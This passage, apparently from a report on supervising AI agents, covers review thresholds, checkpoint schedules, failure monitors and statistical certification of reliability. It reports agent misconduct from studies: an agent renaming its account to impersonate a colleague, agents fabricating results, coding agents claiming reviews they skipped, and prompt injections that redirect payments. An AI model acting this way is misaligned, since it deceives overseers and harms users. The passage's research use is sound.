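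In *To Defer or Not to Defer*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) derive a rule for language models that has the same form as Chow's reject rule but includes the delay to later cases in the cost of a review. If a wrong invoice costs 50 euros and a review costs 4, Chow's threshold is 92%. When the backlog adds 1 euro to the cost of a review, the threshold falls to 90% and the medium-confidence invoices go through unreviewed. When it adds 11 euros, the low-confidence invoices also go through unreviewed.

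The system also has to estimate how accurate the model is at each confidence level, using only the cases it sends to people. If a few lucky results make a level look reliable, the system may stop sending those cases for review and never correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore start from pessimistic estimates, which means more reviews at first. In their tests on medical exam questions, accounting for the queue did not help when experts answered each question before the next one arrived, but it was essential for keeping costs low when they were slower.

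Both papers assume that the human reviewer is always right, which the evidence on catch rates contradicts. They also minimise cost without requiring a minimum level of reliability. In the model by Saketos and colleagues, the system automatically accepts the AI's answer when the review queue is full, whatever the AI's confidence.

The invoice company can still use the idea if it writes the busy-day rule into the policy. On normal days, people review the low and middling groups, which gives 98.1% reliability. On busy days, they review only the low group, which takes 150 reviews per 1,000 invoices and gives 96.6%. The monthly average stays at or above 97% if at most 73% of invoices arrive on busy days. The company has to cap that share in advance and slow the agent once the share reaches the cap.

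## When to stop an agent during a long task

Stopping an agent in the middle of a task may change everything it does afterwards, whereas the busy-day rule changes which invoices people check but not the agent's entries. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's customer records to a new system in 60 steps, and at step 12 it starts matching customers by name instead of by customer number. If someone corrects this at step 15, the agent runs different queries from then on, meets different problems and may make new mistakes.

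An organisation therefore can't use saved runs to compare such policies, although it can for end review. The saved migration contains 45 more steps of work on wrongly matched customers, and those steps don't show whether the corrected run would have succeeded. Chatrath and colleagues write such a policy as $\pi(o_t \mid h_t)$, a rule that chooses an intervention $o_t$, such as a correction or takeover, based on the history $h_t$ visible at that point. The reliability target and the cost are defined as before, but the organisation has to estimate both by running or simulating each candidate policy.

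Testing ten policies on 200 tasks, with three runs of each, takes 6,000 runs. If each run pauses three times for a five-minute review, the test uses 1,500 hours of reviewers' time. Most organisations would probably simulate the reviewer, and the result would then depend on the share of errors they assumed a reviewer would catch.

An agent that failed once may succeed on a second try without any help, so a test of an intervention needs a control. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restore a failed run to the moment before a chosen step, replace the agent's action with one proposed by another model, and let the agent continue five times. As a control, they do the same with the agent's original action. The difference in success rates is the effect of the correction. On 62 failures in a simulated retailer's back office, a single action from the highest-scoring of 13 models raised the success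 rate by 51.3 percentage points. A live supervisor should expect a smaller gain, because that model's input showed that the run had failed, and Canale and Soulis kept only runs that rarely succeeded when replayed without a correction.

### How an early error spreads

The study by Wang and colleagues that found unused evidence in failed runs also traced where the errors came from. Of its 95 runs, 88 come from a public collection of runs in which teams of agents answer questions. A Claude model read each run in full and recorded the earliest error that contributed to the failure.

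Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a run from another collection, set in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent its last 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

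In the question-answering runs, the median error occurred 18% of the way through, and the median gap before the failure became visible was 67% of the run. In 74 of the 95 runs, the agents kept the wrong belief and used it again. In 23, one error influenced several later events. Typically, one agent acquired a false belief about the task and passed it to another agent, which acted on it.

| Kind of error | What happened | Runs |
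|---|---|---|
| Decision | The agent chose badly despite adequate information | 40 |
| Fabrication | The agent asserted a fact, result or check it didn't have | 25 |
| Integration | The agent misread or ignored something in its input | 10 |
| Coordination | Information went wrong in a handoff between agents | 8 |
| Interface | A tool or connection failed | 7 |
| Specification | The task description was defective | 4 |
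| Environment | An external system was at fault | 1 |

An agent, tool or checker flagged a deviation in 29 runs. Agents responded to some sign of trouble in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the underlying belief, so it repeated the same loop. The study covers only failed runs, so it understates how often agents recover, because a run in which they fully repaired the error would probably have succeeded.

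Wang and colleagues illustrate the benefit of early repair with a small calculation that uses illustrative inputs, not measured ones. Each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each step taken while an error is present has a 5% chance of ending in irreversible failure. Without repair, about 10% of tasks get through 100 steps without failing. If each step also has a 25% chance of leading to a repair, about 60% do.

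### Which controls could have caught the errors

For every run, the annotator also listed the controls that would have observed the error and could have acted on it, and chose the most direct one. The main results were:

| Control | Could have reached the error | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent model that judges the evidence | 70 | 11 |
| Task contract fixed before work starts | 64 | 17 |
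| Checking beliefs against the environment | 41 | 17 |
| Rule that ends stalled runs | 38 | 14 |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| Rules enforced on each action | 30 | 3 |
| Tests | 20 | 8 |

Recorded sources were the most direct control mainly for fabrications, which a rule against storing unsourced claims would have rejected. A task contract, which sets out the goal, limits and acceptance criteria, would probably have helped in the runs where a managing agent gave its team a garbled version of the question.

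Human review never ranked as the most direct control, but this is weak evidence against it because the runs involved no people and nobody reran the agents with any of the controls in place. No person has checked the annotations either, although in 59% of the question-answering runs the annotator's starting point was within one step of the mistake that human labellers had called decisive.

Restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated the error. In those cases, the person who stops the agent has to correct the plan or belief as well as undo the last action. A restart can also repeat actions that have already taken effect. In one benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated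 the action in 53% of trials.

### Checkpoints after the plan and before irreversible steps

At a checkpoint after the plan, the agent has done almost no work that could be lost. In the 95 failed runs, 37 errors (39%) arose while someone was setting the task or an agent was deliberating. A reviewer could have seen at most these 37 in the plan, since some of the deliberation happened later. Another 34 arose while an agent was carrying out actions, and the plans in those runs may have been good.

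*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends checkpoints at points of high uncertainty and before consequential changes that are hard to reverse. Checkpoints before irreversible steps work like approval gates, and an organisation with a limit on severe losses needs them regardless of where it places its other checkpoints.

Rules that stop an agent only before irreversible outside actions are a poor way to prevent wasted work. In 92 of the 95 failed runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so such a rule would hardly ever have stopped the agents. If the irreversible step comes near the end, the agent may also have built an hour of work on an early mistake. Canale and Soulis found that late corrections do less good. When they forced a strong model to correct the last step instead of letting it choose which step to correct, its score fell by 17.1 points.

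### Checkpoints at fixed intervals

In the 60-step migration, suppose each step takes the agent one minute and has a 1% chance of introducing an error that spoils all later work. A check takes a reviewer five minutes and, for now, catches every error. The agent then returns to the previous checkpoint and repeats that stretch. With a check every $k$ steps, the expected time in minutes is

$$T(k) = \frac{60}{k} \cdot \frac{k + 5}{0.99^k}$$

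The task has $60/k$ stretches. Each attempt at a stretch takes $k + 5$ minutes, including the check, and the agent needs $1/0.99^k$ attempts on average to complete a stretch without an error.

| Steps between checks | Agent's minutes | Reviewer's minutes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (end only) | 109.7 | 9.1 | 118.8 |
| 30 | 81.1 | 13.5 | 94.6 |
| 20 | 73.4 | 18.3 | 91.7 |
| 10 | 66.3 | 33.2 | 99.5 |
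| 1 | 60.6 | 303.0 | 363.6 |

Checking every 20 steps is fastest. When errors are rare, the best interval is roughly $\sqrt{c/q}$, where $c$ is the length of a check measured in steps and $q$ is the chance of an error per step. Here the formula gives 22 steps. Checkpoints need to be closer together when the agent makes more errors or its work is quicker to check.

Checking every 20 steps is the fastest schedule, but it isn't necessarily the cheapest. Compared with checking only at the end, it saves 36 minutes of the agent's time but takes nine more minutes of the reviewer's. It saves money only if a minute of the reviewer's time costs less than about four minutes of the agent's. If the reviewer's time costs more than that, the company should check once at the end and rerun the failures, unless a final check of all 60 steps takes much longer than five minutes.

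This calculation changes if reviewers miss errors. Suppose each check catches 60% of the errors present, independently of earlier checks, and the agent then goes back to the stretch where the error began. One check at the end gives a reliability of 75%. Checks every 20 steps give 87%, because an error from the first stretch goes through three checks. Only the second schedule meets a target of 85%, whatever a reviewer costs. The assumption of independence is optimistic, since the same person may overlook the same error three times.

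In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested intermediate checks on people. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. The participants usually checked the result, read through the history to find the mistake, corrected it and had the agent redo the rest. Six of the eight said they were unsure when to look, even though they could take control at any time.

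Zhou and colleagues then built a model that schedules checks to minimise the expected time of this cycle. In an experiment with 48 participants, it cut task time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 participants preferred it. A schedule chosen to save time may not meet a reliability target, so an organisation would have to add the target as a constraint.

### Stopping when a monitor detects a problem

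Fixed intervals also interrupt runs that are going well. A monitor can limit pauses to runs that look doubtful. *LEASH* (2026) describes a system in which a weak model operates a computer and hands over to a stronger one when it becomes uncertain. At every third step after the handover, the weak model works out what it would do next. If its uncertainty score is above the 90th percentile of scores from 99 reference tasks, the system discards the strong model's pending action and makes the strong model decide again with more reasoning. A run can have at most six of these checkpoints. An organisation could use the same threshold to alert a person, and the cap would then limit that person's workload.

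A monitor that predicts failure well can still lower an agent's success rate. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict whether a run would fail, with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On questions that require several documents, the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64% to between 35% and 39%.

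An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also ruin one that would have succeeded. Let $p$ be the agent's failure rate without intervention, $r$ the share of failing tasks that the intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of successful tasks that it ruins. The change in reliability is

$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

which is positive only if $p > d/(r+d)$. If an agent fails 10% of its tasks and interventions rescue half of those, they must ruin fewer than 5.6% of the successful ones. The better the agent, the less harm an intervention can afford to do.

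Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring these rates on about 50 tasks, with and without intervention. In their pilot on simulated household tasks, an agent failed 89% of the time, with $r$ about 12% and $d$ about 56%. At those rates, intervention should help whenever the agent fails more than 82% of the time, and in the full test it raised success by up to 2.8 points. A pilot of this size gives only a rough estimate of $d$, because an agent that fails 89% of the time succeeds on only five or six of the 50 tasks.

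These interventions were crude because they warned the agent that failure was likely without identifying what was wrong, whereas a person can give a specific correction such as "match customers by number". In one comparison, the success rate was 57% without intervention, 51% with the trained monitor and 49% with random interventions at the same frequency. This suggests that most of the harm came from the interruption itself. Nearly all of the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to succeed. These runs had at most 15 steps, and agents often had the right answer almost immediately, so the result is consistent with the evidence that errors enter early.

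Even if a monitor had perfectly predicted which runs would fail, intervening in only those runs would have raised the success rate by just 4 to 8 points. Running the agent twice and always keeping the better result would have raised it by 7 to 11 points. Where a second run is safe, it may be a better use of money than a monitor.

Canale and Soulis also tested live supervision, again with models as supervisors. The supervisor saw the run so far before each irreversible action, an average of 17 times per run, and could replace one action per run. Some of the runs would have succeeded without intervention. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the best models at diagnosing finished failures, was the weakest of the five live supervisors. On the same runs, it scored 14.5 points lower live than in hindsight. Part of the gap may be because a live supervisor could act only before irreversible steps. Still, an organisation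 shouldn't choose a monitor by how well it explains past failures.

### How Claude Code users supervise the agent

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy describes what people do when they can either approve an agent's actions or interrupt it. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code but sees only single tool calls from most customers' agents. It timed each turn from when Claude started working until Claude finished, asked a question or was interrupted, and used Claude to classify tasks and reasons.

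The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. So only about one turn in a thousand was long enough for a checkpoint schedule like the one above to matter much.

As users gained experience, they turned on full auto-approval in more sessions (from about 20% to over 40%) and interrupted more turns (from 5% to about 9%). In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and its questions increased faster than interruptions as tasks became more complex.

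Anthropic interprets the pattern as users shifting from approving each action to actively monitoring the agent. This is plausible, but as the company acknowledges, experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. Users who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the product enough to stay. Many interruptions weren't corrections. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing context or a correction, in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

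None of these figures measures whether the agent's work was correct. If experienced users interrupt 9% of turns, the other 91% could contain very few errors or many. The closest data on outcomes come from Anthropic's staff, whose interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025 while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But the models and the product changed over those months, Claude judged which tasks succeeded, and the doubling could be from 20% to 40% or from 45% to 90%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements when an agent has demonstrated its reliability, whereas Anthropic's data show people relaxing them as they gain experience.

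Later changes to the product make these figures hard to update. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents auto mode as a middle option between approving every action and skipping all checks, so a newer auto-approval rate wouldn't be comparable with the 40% figure. The company's later comparison of flagged sessions measured serious harm, not whether the work was correct.

### Agents that decide when to ask

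An agent may stop to ask because of its training, its instructions or both. Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. An organisation that deploys an agent can add a tool for contacting a person and rules for when to use it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives the example of OpenTable, whose customer-service agents follow escalation rules with thresholds that the company can adjust when staff are short.

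Users' instructions have a large effect on how often agents ask questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents use a computer on behalf of simulated users. On tasks that required an action, the agents asked a question in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review first and 16% of cases where the user told them to go ahead.

Without such an instruction, agents seem to ask too rarely and often about the wrong things. The simulated users left out requirements mostly when they wanted information, but only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked questions in more than 5% of those cases. Of the 609 questions from all models, 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% were about something the task didn't require.

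Asking the user questions didn't reliably help either. Among attempts at the same task, those in which the agent asked a question did better for four models and worse for five. This is partly because 9% of the simulated user's answers contradicted the task. Attempts with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. Real users also give wrong answers, but probably not in the same way.

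*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores both missed and needless questions. Each task contains known blockers, meaning missing information that the agent needs. Precision is the share of questions that are relevant to a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the questions resolve. The two combine into

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

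Suppose a task has four blockers. One agent asks five questions, two of which each resolve a blocker, so its precision is 40%, its recall is 50% and its score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.44. Another asks 20 questions, four of which resolve all the blockers, so its precision is 20%, its recall is 100% and its score is 0.33. Only the second agent has the information to finish the task, despite its lower score. Under a reliability target, an organisation should therefore first require enough recall, then choose the agent or prompt that wastes the least of people's time.

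A question also takes up a person's attention, which other agents may need. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models several agents that share one person. Each agent can ask that person for missing information or search for it, for example in a project's tests or past discussions. Once an agent has finished everything it can do without the answer, the best policy uses two thresholds on the number of failed searches to decide whether it should search again or ask. An agent with more work it can do without the answer may do better to ask sooner, presumably because it can keep working while it waits, but the person then receives more questions.

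### What an agent's questions leave uncovered

Let $p$ again be the agent's failure rate without help, and let $m$ be the share of those failures that a question and its answer prevent. If questions do no harm elsewhere, reliability is $1 - p(1-m)$, so the policy reaches its target $Y$ only if

$$m \ge 1 - \frac{1-Y}{p}$$

An agent that fails 20% of the time needs $m$ to be at least 75% to reach a target of 95%.

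Current agents may fall well short of that. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark that puts agents in 2,250 desktop states that already contain an error. The agents recognised the error at most 44% of the time. If the agent with the 20% failure rate asked for help in 44% of its failing cases, and every answer fixed the problem, its reliability would be 88.8%. This figure is only a rough guide because the tasks differ, but both assumptions favour the agent.

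The missed failures are also likely to be the less obvious ones. In another cited study, agents reported an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. An agent that accepts the wrong value has no reason to ask about it. Agents' reports of their own checks are unreliable too. Coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those runs they claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap.

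A policy can still use the agent's questions as one trigger for stopping it, but the other triggers have to work even when the agent is confident, such as a check before each payment or a pause every 20 steps. The organisation can measure $m$ by giving the agent tasks with known blockers and counting the failures in which it never asked a question.

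## Statistical tests that a policy meets its target

The invoice company estimates its reliability figures from a sample, though it has so far treated them as exact. A policy that got 98.1% of 1,000 invoices right may do worse on the next 1,000.

### Why the chosen policy looks better than it is

Suppose the company compares ten policies against its 97% target, and each has a true reliability of 96%. If it tests one of them on 500 invoices, that policy has about a 15% chance of scoring 97% or better by luck. If it tests all ten, each on a different set of 500 invoices, the chance that at least one reaches 97% is about 80%. The company would then choose that policy and get 96% in use. Companies usually try all their thresholds on the same invoices, so the results are correlated and the chance is lower than 80%, but still above 15%.

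Choosing the policy that passes with the fewest reviews adds to the problem, because that policy usually barely passes. The policy with 217 reviews reached exactly 97.0% on the test invoices. Even without a selection effect, its true reliability would be about as likely to fall below the target as above it. Chatrath and colleagues warn that thresholds fitted exactly to the target tend to fail a stricter test on new cases.

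### Choosing on one part and testing on the other

Their remedy has four steps:

1. Split the cases at random into a development set and a qualification set.
2. On the development set, choose the cheapest policy whose estimated reliability exceeds the target by a margin fixed in advance.
3. Freeze the policy, including the threshold, the agent and the review process.
4. Apply the frozen policy to the qualification set and calculate a lower confidence bound on its reliability. The policy qualifies only if this bound reaches the target.

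The margin in step 2 makes the policy more likely to pass step 4, but it requires more reviews. The margin alone does not prove that the policy meets its target. Chatrath and colleagues used a margin of five percentage points in their clinical-audit study.

If the policy fails, the company can adjust the threshold, but it needs new cases for the next attempt. If it reused the same cases, it would be choosing a policy that suits the qualification set.

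The company also has to test the reviewers. If it assumes a review success rate, it has shown that the policy meets its target only under that assumption. If it measures the rate separately, it should use the lower confidence bound. Suppose reviewers got 192 of 200 invoices right. The estimate is 96%, but the 95% lower confidence bound is 92.9%. The policy of reviewing the low and middling groups needs a review success rate of at least 93.25%, so 200 reviews are too few to support it, even before the company allows for uncertainty about the agent.

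### The Clopper–Pearson bound and sample sizes

A common way to calculate the lower bound is the Clopper–Pearson method. For any assumed reliability, the company can calculate the probability of getting at least as many successes as it observed. The 95% lower bound is the reliability at which that probability is 5%, and at any lower reliability the probability is smaller. The method uses exact binomial probabilities, so it remains valid when failures are rare.

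The calculation is simplest when nothing fails. If the true reliability is $r$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $r^n$, so the lower bound is

$$r = 0.05^{1/n}$$

With 298 cases this is just under 99%, and with 299 it is just over. The table shows how many independent cases the company needs to support a target with 95% confidence.

| Failures in the test | 97% target | 99% target | 99.9% target |
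|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 157 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 208 | 628 | 6,294 |

The company has to fix the sample size before the test. If it plans 299 cases, sees one failure and extends the test to 473, the chance of passing a policy that misses its target can rise above 5%.

A small test also rejects many good policies. A policy with a true reliability of 99.5% has a 22% chance of handling 299 cases without a failure. For the invoice company's 97% target, a test of 1,000 invoices allows at most 20 failures. A policy that is 98.1% reliable passes that test about 65% of the time. It passes a test of 2,000 invoices about 94% of the time. So a good policy may fail only because the company tested too few cases.

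Testing several policies at once requires more cases, because each test is another chance for a policy to pass by luck. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% error among the tests. With ten policies, each must pass at 99.5% confidence, which raises the minimum for a 99% target from 299 cases to 528. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), which tests when to restart an agent, corrects its Clopper–Pearson intervals in a similar way.

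### Repeated runs and clustered cases

If a company runs an agent on 100 invoices three times each, it has 100 independent cases, not 300. The extra runs show how much the agent varies on the same invoice, but they add nothing about invoices outside the sample. Chatrath and colleagues therefore keep all runs of a case together. If all 300 runs succeed, the company can safely claim only the 97.0% reliability that 100 independent cases support, instead of the 99% that 300 would support.

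Outcomes on different invoices may also be correlated, because invoices from one supplier share a layout and an agent that misreads one may misread the others. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the sample size by $1 + (m-1)r$, where $m$ is the number of cases per cluster and $r$ is now the correlation between outcomes within a cluster. With ten invoices per supplier and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so 299 cases become about 840. If all of a supplier's invoices always succeed or fail together, the company needs invoices from 299 suppliers, however many each one sends.

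### How conformal risk control sets a threshold

Suppose a program gives a risk score to each action an agent proposes, and the organisation wants to run actions with low scores and stop the rest. Conformal risk control, a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues, includes the safety margin when choosing the threshold between them.

The method needs the scores, a calibration set of $n$ past actions labelled harmful or harmless, and a risk budget $\alpha$, the largest share of harmful actions that the organisation accepts. For a threshold $t$, the loss $L_i(t)$ is 1 if action $i$ is harmful and its score is at most $t$, so that it would have run. Otherwise the loss is 0. The method outputs the highest threshold that satisfies

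$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(t) + 1\right) \le \alpha$$

With 999 calibration actions and a budget of 1%, at most nine harmful actions may have scores below the threshold, because $(9+1)/1000$ is exactly 1%. The 1 is added because the next action's outcome is unknown, and in the worst case that action is also harmful and scores below the threshold.

This works if the calibration actions and the next action are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Someone who also knew the outcome of the next action could set the highest threshold at which at most 1% of all 1,000 actions are harmful and run. The method's threshold is never higher than this, because the method counts the next action as harmful and run whatever its actual outcome. Since each of the 1,000 actions is equally likely to have come last, the last one has at most a 1%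 chance of being harmful and run.

The 1% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as future actions, so an unlucky calibration set can give a threshold that is too high. If the agent proposes well over 1% harmful actions, about 46% of calibration sets in this example would produce a threshold whose true rate is above 1%, usually by a little. An organisation that wants 95% confidence that its own threshold meets the 1% target can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which would allow at most four harmful calibration actions below the threshold instead of nine.

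The guarantee doesn't apply separately to each case or type of case either, so all the harmful actions could be payments. The 1% is a share of all proposed actions, including those the system stopped, so if only a fifth of actions run, up to 5% of those could be harmful. A threshold that stops every action also satisfies the guarantee.

The invoice company can use the method to limit wrong invoices that nobody reviews. If it reviews 40% of invoices and reviewers get 96% of those right, 1.6% of all invoices are still wrong after review. A 97% target allows 3%, which leaves 1.4% for wrong invoices that nobody reviewed. The company can't apply the method directly to overall reliability, because the method requires a loss that never falls as the threshold loosens, and reviewing fewer invoices can raise reliability where the agent is more accurate than the reviewer. The company therefore still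 needs the held-out test for the policy as a whole.

### From KnowNo to CORA

In KnowNo, an early application to agents, Ren and colleagues (2023) had robots ask for help. They calibrated a language model's uncertainty about its next action to decide when it should ask, according to *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026).

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, April 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone. When the agent proposes a tap, a swipe or some text, a model called the Guardian scores the risk of that action on the current screen, so tapping "Cancel" and tapping "Confirm transfer" get different scores. The action runs if its score is at or below the calibrated threshold. Otherwise, a second model, the Diagnostician, explains the risk and recommends asking the user, having the agent reconsider, or aborting. Both models receive the user's original goal in a separate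 field and treat any text on the screen as untrusted.

Feng and colleagues trained the Guardian on 1,588 examples and calibrated the threshold on separate tasks. In a test on 1,075 held-out actions with a budget of 5%, the threshold let 89.95% of actions run. Harmful actions that ran made up 2.42% of all actions, well within the budget. In another test, which examined the Diagnostician at the same threshold, that share was 5.67%, which is over the budget. More actions ran in that test (93.3%), so the Diagnostician may have let through some that the Guardian had stopped. The calibration covers only the Guardian's decision. An organisation that wants the guarantee to hold for the whole system has to calibrate the whole system, including what happens to rejected actions.

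The main comparison uses 150 harmful tasks in 29 apps, such as sharing a password document or obeying a malicious pop-up. CORA chose the right kind of intervention more often than the best competing gate, scoring 85.3% against 55.9%. But harmful steps that ran made up 4.37% of all steps with CORA, compared with 3.58% for AutoGLM, the underlying agent, without it. The trade-off was that more steps ran overall, 79.8% instead of 44.4%. Feng and colleagues call this the goal achievement rate, but they define it by whether actions ran, not whether the user got what they wanted.

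Some of these figures also contradict the paper's definitions. The harmful share of executed actions can't be lower than the harmful share of all actions, yet it is for three of the eight methods. A language model judged harm, and for two of the three kinds of task it was instructed to answer "no" when unsure. The experiment therefore supports CORA's design better than its exact harm rates. The guarantee also wouldn't apply to the 150 tasks, because they come from a different source than the calibration data.

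### How an average hides errors in payment accounts

An agent that pays an invoice fills in several fields, such as the amount, a message and the account number. Hidden text in an email may harmlessly influence the message, but it shouldn't change the account number. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., July 2026) shows that one risk budget for all the fields barely protects the account number.

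An overall violation rate of at most $\alpha$ still allows a rate as high as $\alpha/p$ among fields that name a recipient or an account, where $p$ is their share of all fields, because all the violations may fall there. In their data, $p$ was about 12%, so an overall limit of 1% allows up to about 8% of recipients and accounts to be wrong. On one benchmark, a method with an overall limit of 10% had a violation rate of only 2.9% but let through every attack on a recipient or account.

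To fix this, they sort the fields by role, such as target (the recipient or account), credential, command or content, and calibrate a separate threshold and budget for each role. If an account number's score is too high, the system restores a trusted value where it has one. Otherwise it blocks the value or asks a person.

Separate thresholds need enough data for each role. Because of the added 1, conformal risk control can't certify a budget below $1/(n+1)$ for a role with $n$ calibration fields unless it blocks everything. Recipients and accounts had 145 to 531 fields per model, enough for a budget of 1%. Credentials had at most 22, so Rahman and colleagues pooled them with targets and commands. They state that the resulting guarantee covers the pool but not credentials alone. All six models together had only about 91 credential fields, and certifying a 1% budget at 95% confidence takes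 roughly 300.

They also give a version that holds for all groups at once with a stated confidence. It uses the Clopper–Pearson bound and divides the permitted error among the groups. It is exact only if the fields are independent, so five recipients that an agent fills in during one task don't count as five independent cases.

In tests on recorded runs, attacks succeeded in 39.7% of cases without a defence and in none with the role-based method. However, the method also changed or blocked 30.6% of harmless fields. The share of tasks completed fell from 35.1% to 25.2% when the system restored trusted values, and to 9.9% when it rejected the whole call. With a simpler threshold per field, modelled on an earlier defence, 2.1% of attacks succeeded and 32.3% of tasks were completed with restored values. An organisation with a reliability target may therefore be unable to use the role-based method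 for every field, though it could still use it for payment accounts.

The agents in these recorded runs couldn't react to a block, and attacks made up about 85% to 94% of the relevant fields. The violation rate would be much lower where attacks are rare. The guarantee also covers only field values, so it doesn't stop an agent from choosing the wrong tool or leaving out a step.

### When conditions change after the test

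A certificate applies to the kind of cases it was calibrated on. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) requires the model, its sampling settings, the system prompt and the mix of requests to stay the same for its certificates to hold. If any of these changes, the organisation has to recompute the certificate from newly labelled cases. The mix may include attacks, as long as their share and kind stay the same.

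In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) calibrated thresholds on one dataset and then used them on another, for tasks such as extracting names or answering questions. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. Adjusting the threshold after each result didn't prevent this at any of the seven step sizes he tried, although the same technique helped when conditions changed gradually. These were hard transfers, in which the model's own error rate was above the target from the start.

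In theory, the violation rate after a change exceeds the budget by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new cases, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. This bound is reassuring only if someone knows that distance. Feng and colleagues suggest giving more weight to calibration cases from the apps that users open most, but they don't claim that this restores the original guarantee.

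### Steps that depend on each other

The actions in an agent's run aren't exchangeable, because each depends on what came before. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) cites this as a reason standard statistical bounds don't apply to agents. The risk limit for each action must also be much stricter than the limit for a whole task, because the risks add up over a run.

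*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) treats a complete run as one case, so the steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, provided the runs themselves are exchangeable. But a run of 20 steps then counts only once, so the organisation needs at least 299 harmless runs to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs do harm.

Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next, so the organisation has to test a gate, like a checkpoint, while it is running. Ray proves that scores and recorded runs may not be enough to determine how the gate will perform. A blocked agent might do something worse than the action the gate stopped. A stricter threshold could then increase harm, and the calibration rule would no longer be valid.

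### Dishonest and coarse signals

An agent that reports 99% confidence in everything makes the threshold useless but doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because the calibration relies on labelled outcomes rather than on the agent's reported confidence. Coarse signals also preserve the guarantee, but they offer few thresholds. One model in the clinical-audit study produced only five distinct confidence values, so even the qualifying threshold with the fewest reviews may require many more than necessary.

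A signal that changes after calibration is more dangerous. If a company retrains its agent to finish more work without interruptions, the agent could learn to state higher confidence, and the old threshold would let more errors through. Attackers can also change the signal. Rahman and colleagues' scores depend largely on detecting text that an agent copied from an untrusted source. When new attacks left no exact copy to detect, a single threshold set on the original attacks allowed violations in 4.8% of target fields on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating on the new attacks cut the rate to 0.04%, but the system then interfered with 84% of harmless fields.

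*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) conjectures that, without labelled data from outside, no system can prove that its own confidence is calibrated. The conjecture is unproved, but an organisation should budget for human labelling either way.

### When a certificate is impossible or worthless

Some targets are out of reach for any threshold. Suppose an agent gets 20% of cases wrong, and at most 3% of the results accepted without review may be wrong. Even a perfect signal, which sends only errors to review, has to send 176 of every 1,000 cases, leaving 24 errors among the other 824. Kotte gives the general minimum. If the agent's error rate is $\mu$ and the limit for accepted results is $\alpha$, the share of cases withheld is at least

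$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

With a real confidence signal, the company must review more cases than this minimum, and if the signal is unrelated to errors, it must review every case. The company can calculate the minimum from a sample of labelled cases before it builds anything. If reviewers can't handle that many cases, a better confidence signal won't help.

Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, signal and target. At strict targets, with an error limit of 20% or less, the most successful of three statistical methods certified only 80 of them. It certified so few mainly because the models made too many errors, which a tighter bound can't change.

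A valid certificate can also give an organisation almost no useful information. Ray points out that a conformal guarantee may hold only because the gate blocks everything. The organisation should therefore ask what share of work still goes through and what the budget is, since the budget may be far too generous for the organisation's purpose.

### Checking results as they arrive

A company may prefer to check the results as they come in and stop the test once they look good enough. This invalidates a test that uses an ordinary confidence interval, because an inadequate policy gets another chance to look good enough after every case. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) simulated 2,000 comparisons of game-playing agents with no real difference between them and checked an ordinary interval continuously. In 61% of the comparisons, the interval wrongly indicated a difference at some point, typically after about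 59 hands.

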